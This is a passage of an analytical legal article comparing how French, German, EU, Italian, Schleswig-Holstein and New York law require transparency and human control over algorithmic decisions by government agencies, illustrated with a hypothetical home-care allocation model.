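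Parcoursup gave people more control, but outsiders could see less of how they used it. The government published the national algorithm, which now only managed the offers, while the universities kept their ranking criteria secret. One senator complained that the reform had replaced a criticized national algorithm with somewhat opaque local ones. When the students' union UNEF asked two universities for their algorithms, both refused. The law entitled only applicants to such information, and only after the university had decided on their application.

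In this case, the Constitutional Council recognized a right of access to administrative documents, based on Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which lets society call any public official to account. The Council accepted that some secrecy protects the committees' independence, but held that shutting out everyone except the applicants, even after admissions had ended, went too far. Each university must now publish the criteria it used and state how far it relied on algorithms.

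That does not require disclosing the software, since a report is enough, and it comes too late for the year's applicants. The Council was also reassured that the law required a committee to assess each application on its merits. But two months earlier, France's public auditors had reported that the committees' work was increasingly automated. The Council relied on this legal requirement, and nobody had to show it how often the committees departed from the spreadsheet.

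### Germany: parliament must set the limits

The German ruling is the most directly relevant to state governments because two of them, Hesse and Hamburg, lost the case. In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, a data-analysis system from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It linked police databases that had been separate and could also draw on phone records and the contents of seized phones. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to it, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. Hamburg had passed a statute nearly identical to Hesse's but never applied it.

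The Court held that both statutes violated the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. They did so because they let police analyze data to prevent crimes before there was any identifiable danger, without real limits on the data or the methods. The Court voided Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own, under tight conditions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

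The Court judged the statute's severity by what it permits, although it heard that police did not use their full powers and that the technology of the day would not have let them. Hamburg's parliament had changed the word "analysis" to "interpretation", largely to signal that the system would not evaluate content through self-learning algorithms, but the Court saw no significant difference between the two words. If a parliament wants police to run such analyses before an identifiable danger exists, the statute itself must explicitly exclude self-learning systems and set basic limits on automation. Parliament may leave the technical details to the agencies, as long as they document and publish them.

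The Court was wary of self-learning systems because they can refine the profiles that police officers use, or create new ones, and move away from their original human programming. It warned, "State oversight over the technology could then be rendered impossible." The judges did not ban such systems from all police work, but they required special procedural safeguards. They also mentioned that with software from private companies or foreign states, third parties might manipulate or access data unnoticed. They did not forbid Palantir's product or order Hesse to inspect its code.

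The Court remarked that even software with rigidly programmed functions can be largely beyond scrutiny for its users and the people it affects. This suggests that an agency does not regain control simply by freezing its model.

The ruling has two important limits. It concerns covert surveillance, whose targets usually never learn of it and so cannot sue, whereas the home-care resident at least gets a letter. The judgment also does not list the "special procedural safeguards". The Court declined to decide which safeguards would be sufficient for AI because the complainants had not argued that point well enough.

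### The EU: criteria that people set in advance

Control can also pass to another government, which the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with in 2006 in a case that did not involve AI. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the Court's judges, describes how Spain turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because German authorities had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The alerts gave no reasons. The Court found the refusals unlawful because Spain had not verified that either person was a threat. Advocate General Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, had said that using an alert automatically delegates the decision to the authority that issued it.

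The later case concerned an EU directive that makes airlines send passengers' booking data to a police unit in each member state. Software compares the data with lists of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria". One criterion might flag a passenger who pays cash at the last moment for a route that drug traffickers favor. A Belgian rights group challenged Belgium's version of the law. Biltgen reports that in 2018 and 2019 five out of six people the automated check flagged were false matches.

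In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU let the directive stand but read it narrowly. It held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. An officer has to check every match individually, and the Court added that such software could make this check pointless because it might be impossible to understand why the program had flagged someone. It also reasoned that the passenger might be unable to challenge the match in court for the same reason.

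The judges were also more specific about human review than the French or German courts. Officers need clear and objective criteria for checking a match, and the unit has to keep records of the automated processing and the individual reviews. If the officer and the software disagree, the officer's result takes precedence. The Court required that the supervisors have enough staff and equipment.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ban extends. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), finds the passage ambiguous and thinks the Court may still allow machine learning under very strict conditions. Another Verfassungsblog contributor (2023) also considers the exact scope debatable, but has no doubt that the Court requires meaningful human involvement. A model that developers trained on past cases and then froze does not change its criteria without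 review, so the Court's first reason would not seem to apply to it, but the other two would apply if nobody could work out why it had flagged a passenger.

Gerards also doubts that human involvement prevents discrimination, because officers have their own stereotypes. She trusts the documentation and the access for courts and supervisors more. She seems right about bias, but an officer who can overrule a match also protects an innocent passenger on the day of the flight, which records cannot do.

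A frozen model goes out of date. The Court also addressed this problem by requiring the police units to review their criteria regularly and learn from false matches, so people have to keep updating the criteria.

### Italy: a person who can reject the result

Italy's leading cases arose from a 2015 school reform. The education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country, and some ended up far from home or in a type of school where they had never taught. Lower-ranked colleagues got the posts these teachers had wanted, and the ministry could not explain why.

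The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019 (decision 2270). It treated the rule inside the software as an administrative act, which must be knowable like any other. People had to be able to find out who had written the algorithm, how it was developed, how it reached a decision, which priorities it applied and which data it used. A judge also had to be able to review all of this.

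In December 2019 (decision 8472), the same court added that a person in the process must be able to check the automated result and validate or reject it, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a defense, because in its view a company that supplies tools for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. The judges drew on the constitutional duty of impartial administration and on EU data protection law.

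The court allowed agencies to use algorithms for decisions where officials have discretion, as well as for routine ones. The German procedural law that Mitrou and colleagues cite is stricter and rules out fully automating discretionary decisions. The safeguard depends on the person who can reject the result, but the court did not say how much time or information that person needs. The school software was also a sorting procedure, far simpler than a trained model.

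Italy later turned these principles into legislation. Its 2023 public procurement code repeats the court's requirements almost word for word, including the requirement that a person be able to validate or reject an automated decision. Law 132 of 2025, the country's general AI statute, covers public administration more broadly. Under Article 14, agencies must let people know how an AI system works and must make its use traceable. AI may only support the official's decision, and the official alone remains responsible for it.

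Law 132 reserves the decision for a person, which is stricter than the Council of State's rulings, which let software produce the decision as long as a person could reject it. But the law covers less software. It uses the EU's definition of AI, which generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the teacher-assignment program that started the litigation would probably fall outside the law and remain subject to the court's principles. Article 14 also requires agencies to comply with their existing staff and money, so officials may not have time to disagree with the software.

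Several other countries had legislated earlier. *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe* (Bussani, Ferrari Zumbini and Infantino, 2025) lists rules on automated administration in French, German, Swedish and Portuguese law, all enacted between 2016 and 2021.

### The argument from democracy

The European courts based their rulings mostly on privacy, equal treatment and the right to a remedy. A further argument for state control would hold even if the software violated nobody's privacy.

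Under Germany's constitution, all state authority comes from the people. The Federal Constitutional Court takes this to mean that public power must trace back to voters through people who answer for it. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament passes laws and chooses a government, ministers direct officials, and officials decide cases. In 1995 the Court applied this reasoning to a Schleswig-Holstein law on staff representation and held parts of it unconstitutional because they let bodies that did not answer to voters make binding decisions about how officials did their work.

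Software can break the same chain. Suppose a candidate for governor promises more generous home care, wins, and appoints a new head of the agency. If the agency controls its model, the new head can order staff to give more weight to needing help with bathing. If only the vendor can change the weights, or if the model sets them by itself, the formula stays the same after voters replace the governor, even if residents have received good explanations throughout.

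The German court came closest to applying this argument to software in 2009, in a case about voting computers. It held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without special technical knowledge, and that the machines used in the 2005 federal election did not allow this. Administrative decisions differ from elections, and no court has demanded that every citizen be able to check a benefits formula. For benefits, it seems enough that officials can check the formula and that voters can remove the people responsible for those officials.

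No data can settle whether a state should give one resident ten more hours or take another person off the waiting list, which is roughly the choice that Nebraska faced. In a democracy, whoever makes that choice should be somebody voters can remove. An opponent could reply that good software serves the public better than officials do. Aguilon, in *Le caractère démocratique de l'usage d'algorithmes dans la décision publique*, contrasts the general will, which is subjective and necessarily human, with an objective, technical general interest that algorithms can identify almost immediately. That may be true for some questions, such as how to time traffic lights, but not for choices like Nebraska's.

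A better objection is that officials have always relied on tools they do not fully understand. A minister who signs a pension regulation, for example, has not checked the actuary's tables. This objection seems correct. The democratic argument therefore supports control over the rules and over who may change them, but it does not show that an official must re-examine each of the 40,000 home-care decisions. The case for human review of individual decisions has to rest on each person's right to a correct decision and a remedy.

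### Is there an American equivalent?

American courts have a doctrine that sounds similar, under which a private party may help the government regulate if it remains subordinate to the government. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the law gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they regulated. Four years later the Court upheld a revised coal law, under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve or change them.

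The doctrine arguably applies to software because vendors can make policy. A company does so when it decides how many hours of care a person gets for difficulty bathing. If the agency cannot see or change such choices, as in Houston, the company is hardly subordinate to it. Part of the doctrine also binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. In 1928 the Supreme Court relied on due process to strike down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbors block a home for the elderly poor without any standard to follow or any official who could overrule them.

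State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a private foundation that taxed cotton growers to pay for pest control. The court considered, among other things, whether a state agency could meaningfully review the foundation's actions.

The closest parallel to a software update is a Pennsylvania case about workers' compensation. State law required doctors to rate injuries under the "most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association, a private body. A low rating could limit how long a worker received benefits. In Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board (2017), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held this requirement unconstitutional because the association could rewrite the standard whenever it liked and the legislature had kept no control over the result. Lawmakers responded in 2018 by naming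 a particular edition in the statute. Courts in other states are free to rule differently, as New Mexico's supreme court did in 1996 when it upheld a similar reference.

The case against an American equivalent is stronger on the whole. The best-known limits on delegation concern Congress and do not bind the states. Courts also accept very limited government control. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company projects the costs of telephone and internet subsidies, and those projections determine what carriers must pay. Under the Federal Communications Commission's rules, the projections take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court found it enough that the commission had the final say. An official who approves every number the home-care model produces would probably meet that standard, although she would not satisfy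 the CJEU.

The doctrine also covers only private parties that hold public power, so it doesn't apply to a state that builds its own self-learning system and then can no longer follow what it does. The French ban would cover that system if it made decisions on its own. In 2017 the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies may generally use machine learning without violating the limits on delegation, since officials still have to specify what the algorithm should optimize. Their argument is reasonable for a model the agency designed, but less convincing for one it bought ready-made, because the vendor may also have chosen the goal.

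None of the plaintiffs in Idaho, Arkansas, Houston or Michigan won on this ground, and a lawyer for the home-care resident would do better to begin with due process. She might also cite a federal Medicaid regulation, since many home-care programs are part of Medicaid. The regulation forbids a state's Medicaid agency to delegate the authority to issue policies and rules on program matters to anyone but its own officials. It is unclear whether a weight in a vendor's model counts as a policy, but a judge could decide that without new constitutional doctrine.

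### When the vendor replaces a fixed model

The rulings on self-learning systems leave a gap when a vendor updates the model. The home-care model never learns while in use, so it cannot revise its own rules. But if the vendor installs a new version on a Monday morning and the agency finds out that Friday evening, the agency will already have sent out about 800 decisions from a model that no official approved.

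The French ruling's ban on self-revising software would not apply here, because people at the vendor made the change. But the duty of mastery would apply, because it expressly covers changes in the algorithm. The Conseil constitutionnel placed that duty on whoever is responsible for the processing, which here means the agency. An agency that does not know which version decided a case cannot explain the case in detail, so it has failed in that duty.

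For passenger screening, at least, the human in control has to be an official, because the directive requires the police units to set and regularly review the criteria themselves, together with other competent authorities. The CJEU's wording alone is less strict. It excludes systems that change their criteria "without human intervention or review", but a vendor's engineer could do the intervening or reviewing. A state that copied only that phrase into its own law would therefore let the engineer control the criteria.

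The Italian principles would require the agency to disclose the new version and let an official reject its results one by one. This is weak protection against a bad update, because an official who sees 160 cases a day may notice one strange result but is unlikely to notice that everyone with diabetes has lost two hours.

None of these courts explained what an agency must do to validate a replacement. An agency could plausibly run last month's 3,300 cases through both versions before the switch. If 100 come out differently, officials can read those 100 and decide whether the law supports the change. The agency would need the vendor to give notice and keep the old version running during the review, and whether the vendor has to do so depends on the contract.

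A legislature could also follow Pennsylvania and name the permitted version in the statute. That gives elected representatives complete control over updates, but they would have to pass a law to correct a single wrong weight, and people could keep losing care because of a known error until they did. The Federal Constitutional Court described a more practical division of labor for police software. Parliament decides what kinds of data and methods the software may use, and the agency settles the technical details within those limits and publishes them. For the home-care model, the agency would approve and publish each new version, with the approval dated before the first letter goes out.

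## How did Schleswig-Holstein write both duties into law?

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein passed its IT Deployment Act (IT-Einsatz-Gesetz, or ITEG) in March 2022, eleven months before the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software in Hesse and Hamburg. The act has 13 short sections and applies to both state and local authorities. Each authority must ensure the transparency and *Beherrschbarkeit* of the AI it uses. *Beherrschbarkeit* means that people can master the software, which is close to what the French Constitutional Council called *maîtrise*.

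The state government, the Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, gave its reasons in the draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Digitalisierung und Bereitstellung von offenen Daten* (2021). It argued that opaque decisions leave people unsure of their legal position, and that nobody can check what an authority does unless it acts transparently. It also worried that algorithms that change could affect decisions in unforeseeable ways. It wanted the law to make people answerable for any decision the software makes or helps to make.

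The state parliament's digital committee recommended the act in February 2022, with three parties in favour and two abstaining. The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Bericht und Beschlussempfehlung* (2022) prints the committee's version beside the government's draft, and the two texts of the ITEG differ by one word. Parliament amended the act in December 2023, so some details of the 2022 text may have changed.

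### Which software the act covers

The act regulates "data-driven information technologies" and describes them twice. The first description covers automated procedures that independently compare or interpret data to solve complex tasks. These procedures weight each piece of data using their own earlier evaluations, or reference data that people have already evaluated. The home-care model fits this description well, because its developer trained it on old forms (the reference data) and the hours that officials had awarded (the evaluations).

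The second description is narrower. It mentions neural networks and machine learning, and describes the software as developing the parameters of its decisions further "without active intervention". A model with frozen weights did this during training but no longer does it in use, so an agency that wanted to avoid the act could argue that the act doesn't cover its model.

The premier's office, however, evidently did not think that software has to learn in use for the ITEG to apply. In May 2023 it recommended releasing ChatGPT for use in the state administration. The Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Zulässigkeit des Einsatzes von textbasierten Dialogsystemen unter Nutzung maschinellen Lernens* (2023) classifies ChatGPT as an assistance system under the act, although ChatGPT does not change its weights while an official uses it.

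Software that only follows rules written by people falls outside both descriptions, though some of it is harmful. For example, a German copy of MiDAS, Michigan's rule-based fraud detector, would be subject to general administrative law but probably to none of the ITEG's safeguards.

### Four prohibited uses

The act forbids authorities to use data-driven software for four purposes:

1. Using direct force against people's lives or bodies.

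2. Processing personal data to judge someone's personality, work performance, resilience, or cognitive or emotional abilities, or to predict whether people will commit crimes.

3. Identifying people en masse at gatherings by their biometric features.

4. Issuing an administrative decision that involves discretion or a margin of judgment.

An authority that breaks one of these bans may not use the resulting information, and any decision it issues is void. This is a severe sanction in German law because a void decision never takes effect, whereas a merely unlawful one usually stands unless someone challenges it in time.

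California's CSRA score, which predicts felony arrests, would be illegal under the second ban if it counted as data-driven software. The ban might also cover the home-care model. The form records whether the resident can bathe alone and may well include questions about her memory, so her lawyer could argue that the model evaluates her physical and cognitive abilities. The agency would answer that the assessor evaluated them and the model only converts the answers into hours. The agency seems to have the better argument, because the ban depends on the purpose of the processing, which here is to set hours.

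The fourth ban is a bigger obstacle. (Federal law governs most long-term care in Germany, so the example has to assume a care program under state law.) If the state law fixes the hours for each finding, such as three hours for someone who cannot climb stairs, the official has no discretion and the agency may use a model. But it would hardly need one, since a few written rules would produce the same number. A trained model would be more useful where the law requires officials to judge how much help is appropriate, but the act forbids using one there. The agency could still use AI to read medical letters or find missing documents, as long as this does not count as using it to issue the decision.

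The scope of the word "issuing" is unclear. The federal rule that Mitrou and colleagues cite restricts *fully* automated decisions, but the ITEG's ban omits the word "fully". Read literally, the ban would stop an official from even consulting a model before a discretionary decision. A narrower reading, that the software may not make the decision itself, fits better with the rest of the act, which has rules for software that only prepares decisions. But if an agency relied on the narrower reading and lost in court, its decisions would have been void from the start.

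### Three automation levels

An authority must assign each system to one of three levels and record the choice in a separate declaration. The level determines which safeguards apply.

| Level | What the software does | What it might do in the home-care agency | Decision void without a full notice? | AI objection available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistance system | Selects relevant information and ranks the factors. An official decides whether to use it and whether to accept, reject or rerun the result. | An official with a difficult case asks the model for a second view. | No | No |
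| 2. Delegation | Works on a task permanently, without anyone starting it in each case. It can decide alone in foreseeable situations and get staff to help with problems. | The model processes every form and passes on the ones it cannot handle. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Autonomous decision | Also solves problems by itself and decides alone in unforeseen situations. | The model also decides cases unlike any in its training data. | Yes | Yes |

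The home-care agency's use of its model is closer to Level 2 than Level 1, because it runs every form through the model, while an official at Level 1 also chooses whether to use the software. But the agency has a motive to choose Level 1, because the two strongest safeguards begin at Level 2, and it could point out that an official signs every decision. The act does not deal with signatures that have become a formality, so an agency with one official signing 160 decisions a day might declare Level 1 and keep that label until somebody sued.

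At Level 2, the software may improve how it solves the task without human intervention. Unlike the French Constitutional Council, Schleswig-Holstein does not require the agency to validate each change, at least for decisions that involve no discretion. The state relies on safeguards that become stricter as the level rises.

### What the resident would find out

An authority must disclose the algorithm, its "data basis", and a plain-language description of how the algorithm works and the logic of its decisions. If people communicate with the software directly, the authority must tell them beforehand that they are not talking to a human and offer them a way to reach one.

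The resident's letter would also need a notice that discloses the algorithm and states how far the agency used the software, naming and explaining the automation level. At Levels 2 and 3, the notice must also tell her about the AI objection and what happens if she uses it. At those two levels, the decision is void if any of this information is missing.

This gives agencies a strong reason to get their letters right, but it also means a small mistake can have serious consequences. If a new letter template omitted the sentence about the automation level and nobody noticed for a week, the home-care agency would have sent out 800 void decisions. The resident might benefit, since her earlier award of 30 hours would continue if it had not expired. A neighbor who had just been granted care for the first time would be worse off, because his award would also be void.

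Even a perfect notice would not tell the resident why she lost ten hours, because a general description of the algorithm is the same in all 40,000 letters. For the facts of her own case, she would have to rely on the state's general duty to give reasons, which, like the federal one, has an exception for decisions issued with automatic equipment. The ITEG requires "methods for checking and tracing" how the software reaches decisions, which an agency could use to find out what lowered her number. But the act does not require the agency to put the answer in her letter or to test whether it is true.

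Disclosure also has broad exceptions. An agency may withhold the algorithm and the data to protect personal data, the rights of third parties or a public interest in secrecy, as long as it states which ground applies. A vendor's trade secret is an obvious example of a third-party right. The EU Court of Justice later required such secrets to be weighed against the person's interests, but the ITEG provides no procedure for doing so.

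The drafting causes two further problems:

- The plain-language description accompanies the disclosure. An agency that disclosed nothing could argue that it owed no description either, although a person would need one most in that situation.

- The notice in each letter must disclose the algorithm, and this provision does not repeat the exceptions. A letter that protects a trade secret might therefore count as incomplete, which would make the decision void. A court would probably apply the exceptions here too, but the wording does not guarantee it.

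### How officials stay in control

The act is more specific about control than about explanation. Authorities may use the software only under human supervision and must name a contact person. They must be able at any time to attribute every significant decision in a case to a particular employee. The responsible staff can change any decision the software made or largely prepared.

An employee has to take over a task in four situations:

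1. The applicant points out weighty circumstances that speak against automated processing.

2. Someone reports a problem with the processing.

3. The software cannot do the task for technical reasons.

4. The software stays within its set parameters, but its results do not serve their purpose.

For each of these, the authority needs a process that lets an employee switch the software off and do the work by hand. This requirement covers most of what the home-care agency would have to show about stopping its system.

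The committee's only change was to insert the word "weighty" in the first situation. Under the government's draft, any circumstance that counted against automation could have been enough. If the resident's daughter, who used to help her every evening, has just moved away, that should still qualify. The change presumably protects agencies from processing thousands of cases by hand over trivial complaints, though it also gives them a reason to dismiss legitimate ones.

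Arkansas's diabetes error is an example of the fourth situation, because the software ran as programmed and still produced the wrong hours. Under the ITEG, employees would have had to take over, but somebody would first have had to notice the error, which in Arkansas happened only during a lawsuit. Authorities must check regularly that their use of the software complies with the act, but the act does not specify how often, how many cases they must examine or what error rate is too high.

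The higher the automation level, the more an authority must do to keep the software under control. The required measures include defining who may correct decisions, training staff to supervise the software and making it possible to lower the automation level. Lowering the level gives the home-care agency an alternative to shutting the software down completely. If officials began to doubt the model, they could decide cases themselves and consult it only when they wanted to.

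The act also partly covers software updates by vendors. An authority that uses an outside company must have a contract that binds the company to the act's requirements. The authority must also protect the software against unwanted or unauthorized changes and be able to restore proper operation, either by going back to a version that worked or by entering additional parameters. This would help the authority reverse a bad update, but the act does not set out a procedure for approving a new version before it goes into use.

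### The AI objection

Anyone who receives a decision based on a Level 2 or 3 system can demand that a human review it and then confirm, change or cancel it. The act calls this demand a *KI-Rüge*, or AI objection. It is free, and the person has one month from receiving the decision to make it in writing, electronically or by having the office write it down. The provision does not require the person to identify a mistake.

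After an objection, the law treats the decision as if the authority had never delivered it, according to the text printed by the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag. Only a human may issue the new decision, and that person must also check any information the software processed in preparing the old one. An official who glanced at the model's 20 hours and signed again would not meet this requirement. She would have to check at least the form, and perhaps the assessor's notes.

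While the home-care resident waited, the cut would not apply, and she would keep her 30 hours if last year's award was still running. If that award had expired, she would have no hours, not even the reduced 20, until the official decided. A first-time applicant who had been granted some hours but wanted more would face the same risk. This is presumably why the notice has to explain the practical as well as the legal consequences of an objection.

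The one-month limit applies only to the person. The act sets no deadline for the agency's new decision, although German procedural law usually lets people sue an authority that has done nothing for three months. If one resident in 20 objected, officials would have to decide 2,000 cases a year from scratch. At an hour per case, this would take slightly more than one full-time employee.

In many cases, German law already allows an ordinary administrative objection (*Widerspruch*), which also leads the authority to re-examine its decision. The AI objection guarantees a new decision by a person and costs nothing even if it fails. But it is no longer available once someone files an ordinary objection or another formal remedy, and in case of doubt the authority treats a complaint as an ordinary objection. A resident who writes "I object" could therefore lose the free human review without knowing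 that she had a choice.

The larger weakness is that the right depends on the agency's own classification. If the home-care agency declares its model an assistance system, the resident gets no AI objection, and the agency doesn't have to mention one in her letter. She could argue in court that the model belongs at Level 2. If she won, the decision in her case would also be void, because the notice was incomplete. An agency that classifies its system too low therefore risks having its decisions voided, but only if somebody finds out how the system works in practice.

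### Who checks compliance?

Katharina Simbeck, a professor at the HTW Berlin university of applied sciences, evaluated the legislation in *FAccT-Check on AI Regulation* (2022). She criticized it for having wide exceptions, no supervisory authority and no duty to disclose training data, and for leaving audit criteria to later ordinances.

The first criticism is correct and probably the most serious. The authority that uses the software also classifies it, assesses its risks and checks whether its use is lawful. Courts can intervene when someone sues, and the data protection authority can examine how agencies handle personal data, but the act gives nobody the job of inspecting the systems. Schleswig-Holstein's state government complained in its 2021 draft that state law provided no supervision of how agencies choose training data, but the act left that supervision to the agencies themselves.

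Simbeck's point about training data is more debatable. The duty to disclose the "data basis" could cover the data used for training, but the act does not define the term. Either way, agencies must document where the data came from, who supplied it, and when and in what context someone collected it. They must also make sure the data is valid and does not discriminate. Idaho's faulty budget records would hardly have met that standard. However, the act does not require agencies to publish this documentation, so outsiders might never see it.

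The lack of audit criteria matters most to anyone who wants proof that an agency complies. The act allows but does not require the ministry responsible for the state's IT to set binding minimum standards by ordinance. It lists possible subjects, including tests of whether training data is suitable and whether a system works properly, record-keeping, and procedures for switching software off. Where the ministry has set no standard, each agency decides for itself what counts as a traceable decision or a controllable system. Two agencies could run the same model, test it in different ways and both report that they comply.

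The act requires the state government to study its effects with scientific support and to report to parliament within four years, so the first report was due in spring 2026. To settle whether the safeguards work, the report would need to include the number of Level 2 and 3 decisions, the number of AI objections and, especially, how often the human reviewer reached a different result. If reviewers changed 40% of the contested decisions, the software would need attention, while a figure near zero could mean either that the software was accurate or that the reviewers were deferring to it.

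### The 2026 bill

In March 2026 the state government proposed a wider law to speed up digital administration, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung der Digitalisierung* (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, 2026), which would rename the ITEG the Artificial Intelligence Deployment Act (KIEG). The government admitted that the old name had left the act's rules unknown to many. It called this a problem because authorities were using more AI and the act was supposed to reduce the risks. The admission matters because the act's safeguards depend on officials classifying their own systems and writing correct notices.

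The bill would also add a sentence stating that the act supplements the EU's AI Act. The government reasoned that the EU regulation applies only where the EU has the power to legislate, so states can still regulate administrative procedure and how their authorities are organized. On this view, the EU law can set requirements for the home-care model as a product, while the state law determines what the resident's letter must contain and who must make the decision if she objects.

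The bill leaves the automation levels, the notice, the AI objection and the two descriptions of the software unchanged. Keeping those descriptions could cause trouble, because under the EU's definition an AI system *may* adapt after deployment but does not have to. A model that does not adapt after deployment can therefore count as AI under the EU regulation, while an agency could still argue that the state law does not cover it. Copying the EU definition would have closed this gap.

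Other parts of the bill would probably increase the number of automated decisions. Authorities would have to offer their services electronically by 2028, and residents would generally have to use a digital account to deal with them. In a submission to parliament, the digital rights group Digitalcourage (2026) described the aim as "digital only" administration. The bill would extend the ITEG's general principles, such as human oversight and transparency, to this wider program. It would also let authorities refuse freedom-of-information requests to protect the state's information security. Such refusals can help keep attackers from learning how state systems work, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to check whether an agency has classified its software correctly.

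Parliament first debated the bill on March 19, 2026 and sent it to its economic and digital committee, with the finance committee advising, according to the minutes of the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag (2026). D64 (2026), a digital policy association, welcomed the bill's aim in July and sent recommendations for the rest of the legislative process. On September 23, ntv's *Digitales Bürgerkonto ab 2028* (2026) still described the compulsory account as a plan and reported that welfare associations had open questions about how easy it would be to use.

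## What do American states require of their own agencies?

In 2024 New York passed a law with some of the same aims as Schleswig-Holstein's, then removed its main safeguards eight weeks after the governor signed it. Several other states have statutes on how their agencies use AI. Most require an inventory, a policy or an assessment of the system as a whole, and few deal with the reasons an agency gives to a particular person.

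### New York's LOADinG Act as first passed

The act's name stands for "legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 21, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543*. It applied to state agencies that used automated systems to deliver public benefits or to do anything that materially affected people's rights, liberties, safety or welfare, or that affected a statutory or constitutional right. An agency could not use or buy a system for these purposes unless the system was under "continued and operational meaningful human review".

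The amending bill published by the New York State Senate still shows the deleted definition of that phrase in brackets. The definition required one or more people to review, oversee and control the automated process. These people had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision it made or recommended.

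This definition was fairly demanding because it covered the process as well as the single case and required reviewers to know how the system could fail. But it set no time for a review, so an official who signed 160 home-care decisions a day, one every three minutes, could have met it and still missed a wrong number. It also did not require the agency to record how often reviewers changed a result.

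The act did require evidence about the system itself. Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403* reproduces the duty to complete an impact assessment, signed by a person responsible for the human review. The agency had to evaluate whether the system could achieve its stated objectives, describe its algorithms and training data, and test it for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and foreseeable misuse.

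The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years and before any material change that might affect outcomes. This would have helped with the vendor's unannounced Monday-morning update, because the home-care agency would have needed a new signed assessment before the new version decided any cases.

If an assessment found discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. The act set no minimum level of bias and gave the agency no time to fix the problem first. But the agency carried out or commissioned the assessment itself, so it had a motive to find no bias. The duty to stop also did not cover errors that were neither discriminatory nor biased. An assessor might have called Arkansas's diabetes error disability discrimination. But if the software had wrongly cut everyone's hours by a fifth, this provision would not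 have required the state to switch it off, even if the accuracy test had exposed the error.

The act was weakest on explanation. The assessment had to describe the agency's procedure for telling people about the system and their rights, but only if the agency had one. The home-care resident would have gained a trained reviewer and a tested model, but her letter could have stayed as vague as before.

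### What the amendments removed

New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. Governor Hochul signed the amendments to the LOADinG Act on February 14, 2025. The newsletter Byte Back reports that they removed the provisions on meaningful human review and impact assessments. Removing the assessments also removed the duty to stop a biased system. Public.Law's copy of the impact assessment section is marked "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025".

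Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the act, blames Hochul for weakening its transparency provisions, according to Route Fifty. The Federation of American Scientists missed the change, and its 2026 memo still describes the act as requiring agencies to publish an impact assessment.

Legislators tried again within months. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) restored the definition of meaningful human review, the signed assessments and the duty to stop, and extended them to counties, cities, school districts and public universities. Agencies would have had to publish each assessment, with some redactions, and send it to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before they started using the tool.

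This version of the bill was written as if agencies would review decisions, but it never clearly required them to. It required an assessment for tools that an agency used "with continued and operational meaningful human review", but the section it cited for permission to use those tools required only a public list.

The bill became law in December 2025, and the state repealed most of it two months later. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), which Gonzalez herself introduced, repeals the whole article containing these duties. Hochul signed it on February 13, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026).

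Anyone who looks up the law online may still get the wrong answer. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated decision-making tools by government agencies* (2026) shows a section of the repealed article as if it will remain law until July 2028. An older page, the Senate's *Impact assessments* (2025), gives December 12, 2026 as the date on which the assessments and the duty to stop take effect. The 2026 act repeals the article, so the better reading is that neither duty will apply. The 2028 date probably comes from another section of the act, which sets when the rest of the 2025 law expires.

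### What New York still requires

The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by state agencies* (2026) requires each state agency to publish a yearly list of the tools it uses for decisions such as hiring, pay and dismissal, with each tool's description, starting date and purpose. The Senate's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools used by covered entities* (2026) requires the same of counties, cities, school districts and public universities "to the extent feasible". The home-care model would not appear on these lists because it makes decisions about residents, not employees.

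The model that weighed the resident's answers should appear in the state's AI inventory. The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory* requires the state's technology office to publish one every December 30. The inventory covers AI that materially affects people's safety, welfare or rights, such as their eligibility for government benefits. Software that follows simple predefined rules is exempt, so a New York version of MiDAS might not be listed. The State of New York's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) lists each system's agency, vendor, product, main capability and purpose. The resident could learn from such an entry that a model exists and who sold it, but not how it weighed her answers or whether anyone had tested it.

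The third duty protects public employees' jobs, and it may limit automation more than the other two. An agency may not use AI in a way that leads to layoffs or shorter working hours, or transfer employees' current duties to an AI system. If nurses set home-care hours today, a New York agency could not simply hand that job to a model. *Legislative Victory* (2026), a summary by the public employees' union CSEA, reports that the 2025 law extended this protection to local government and public universities.

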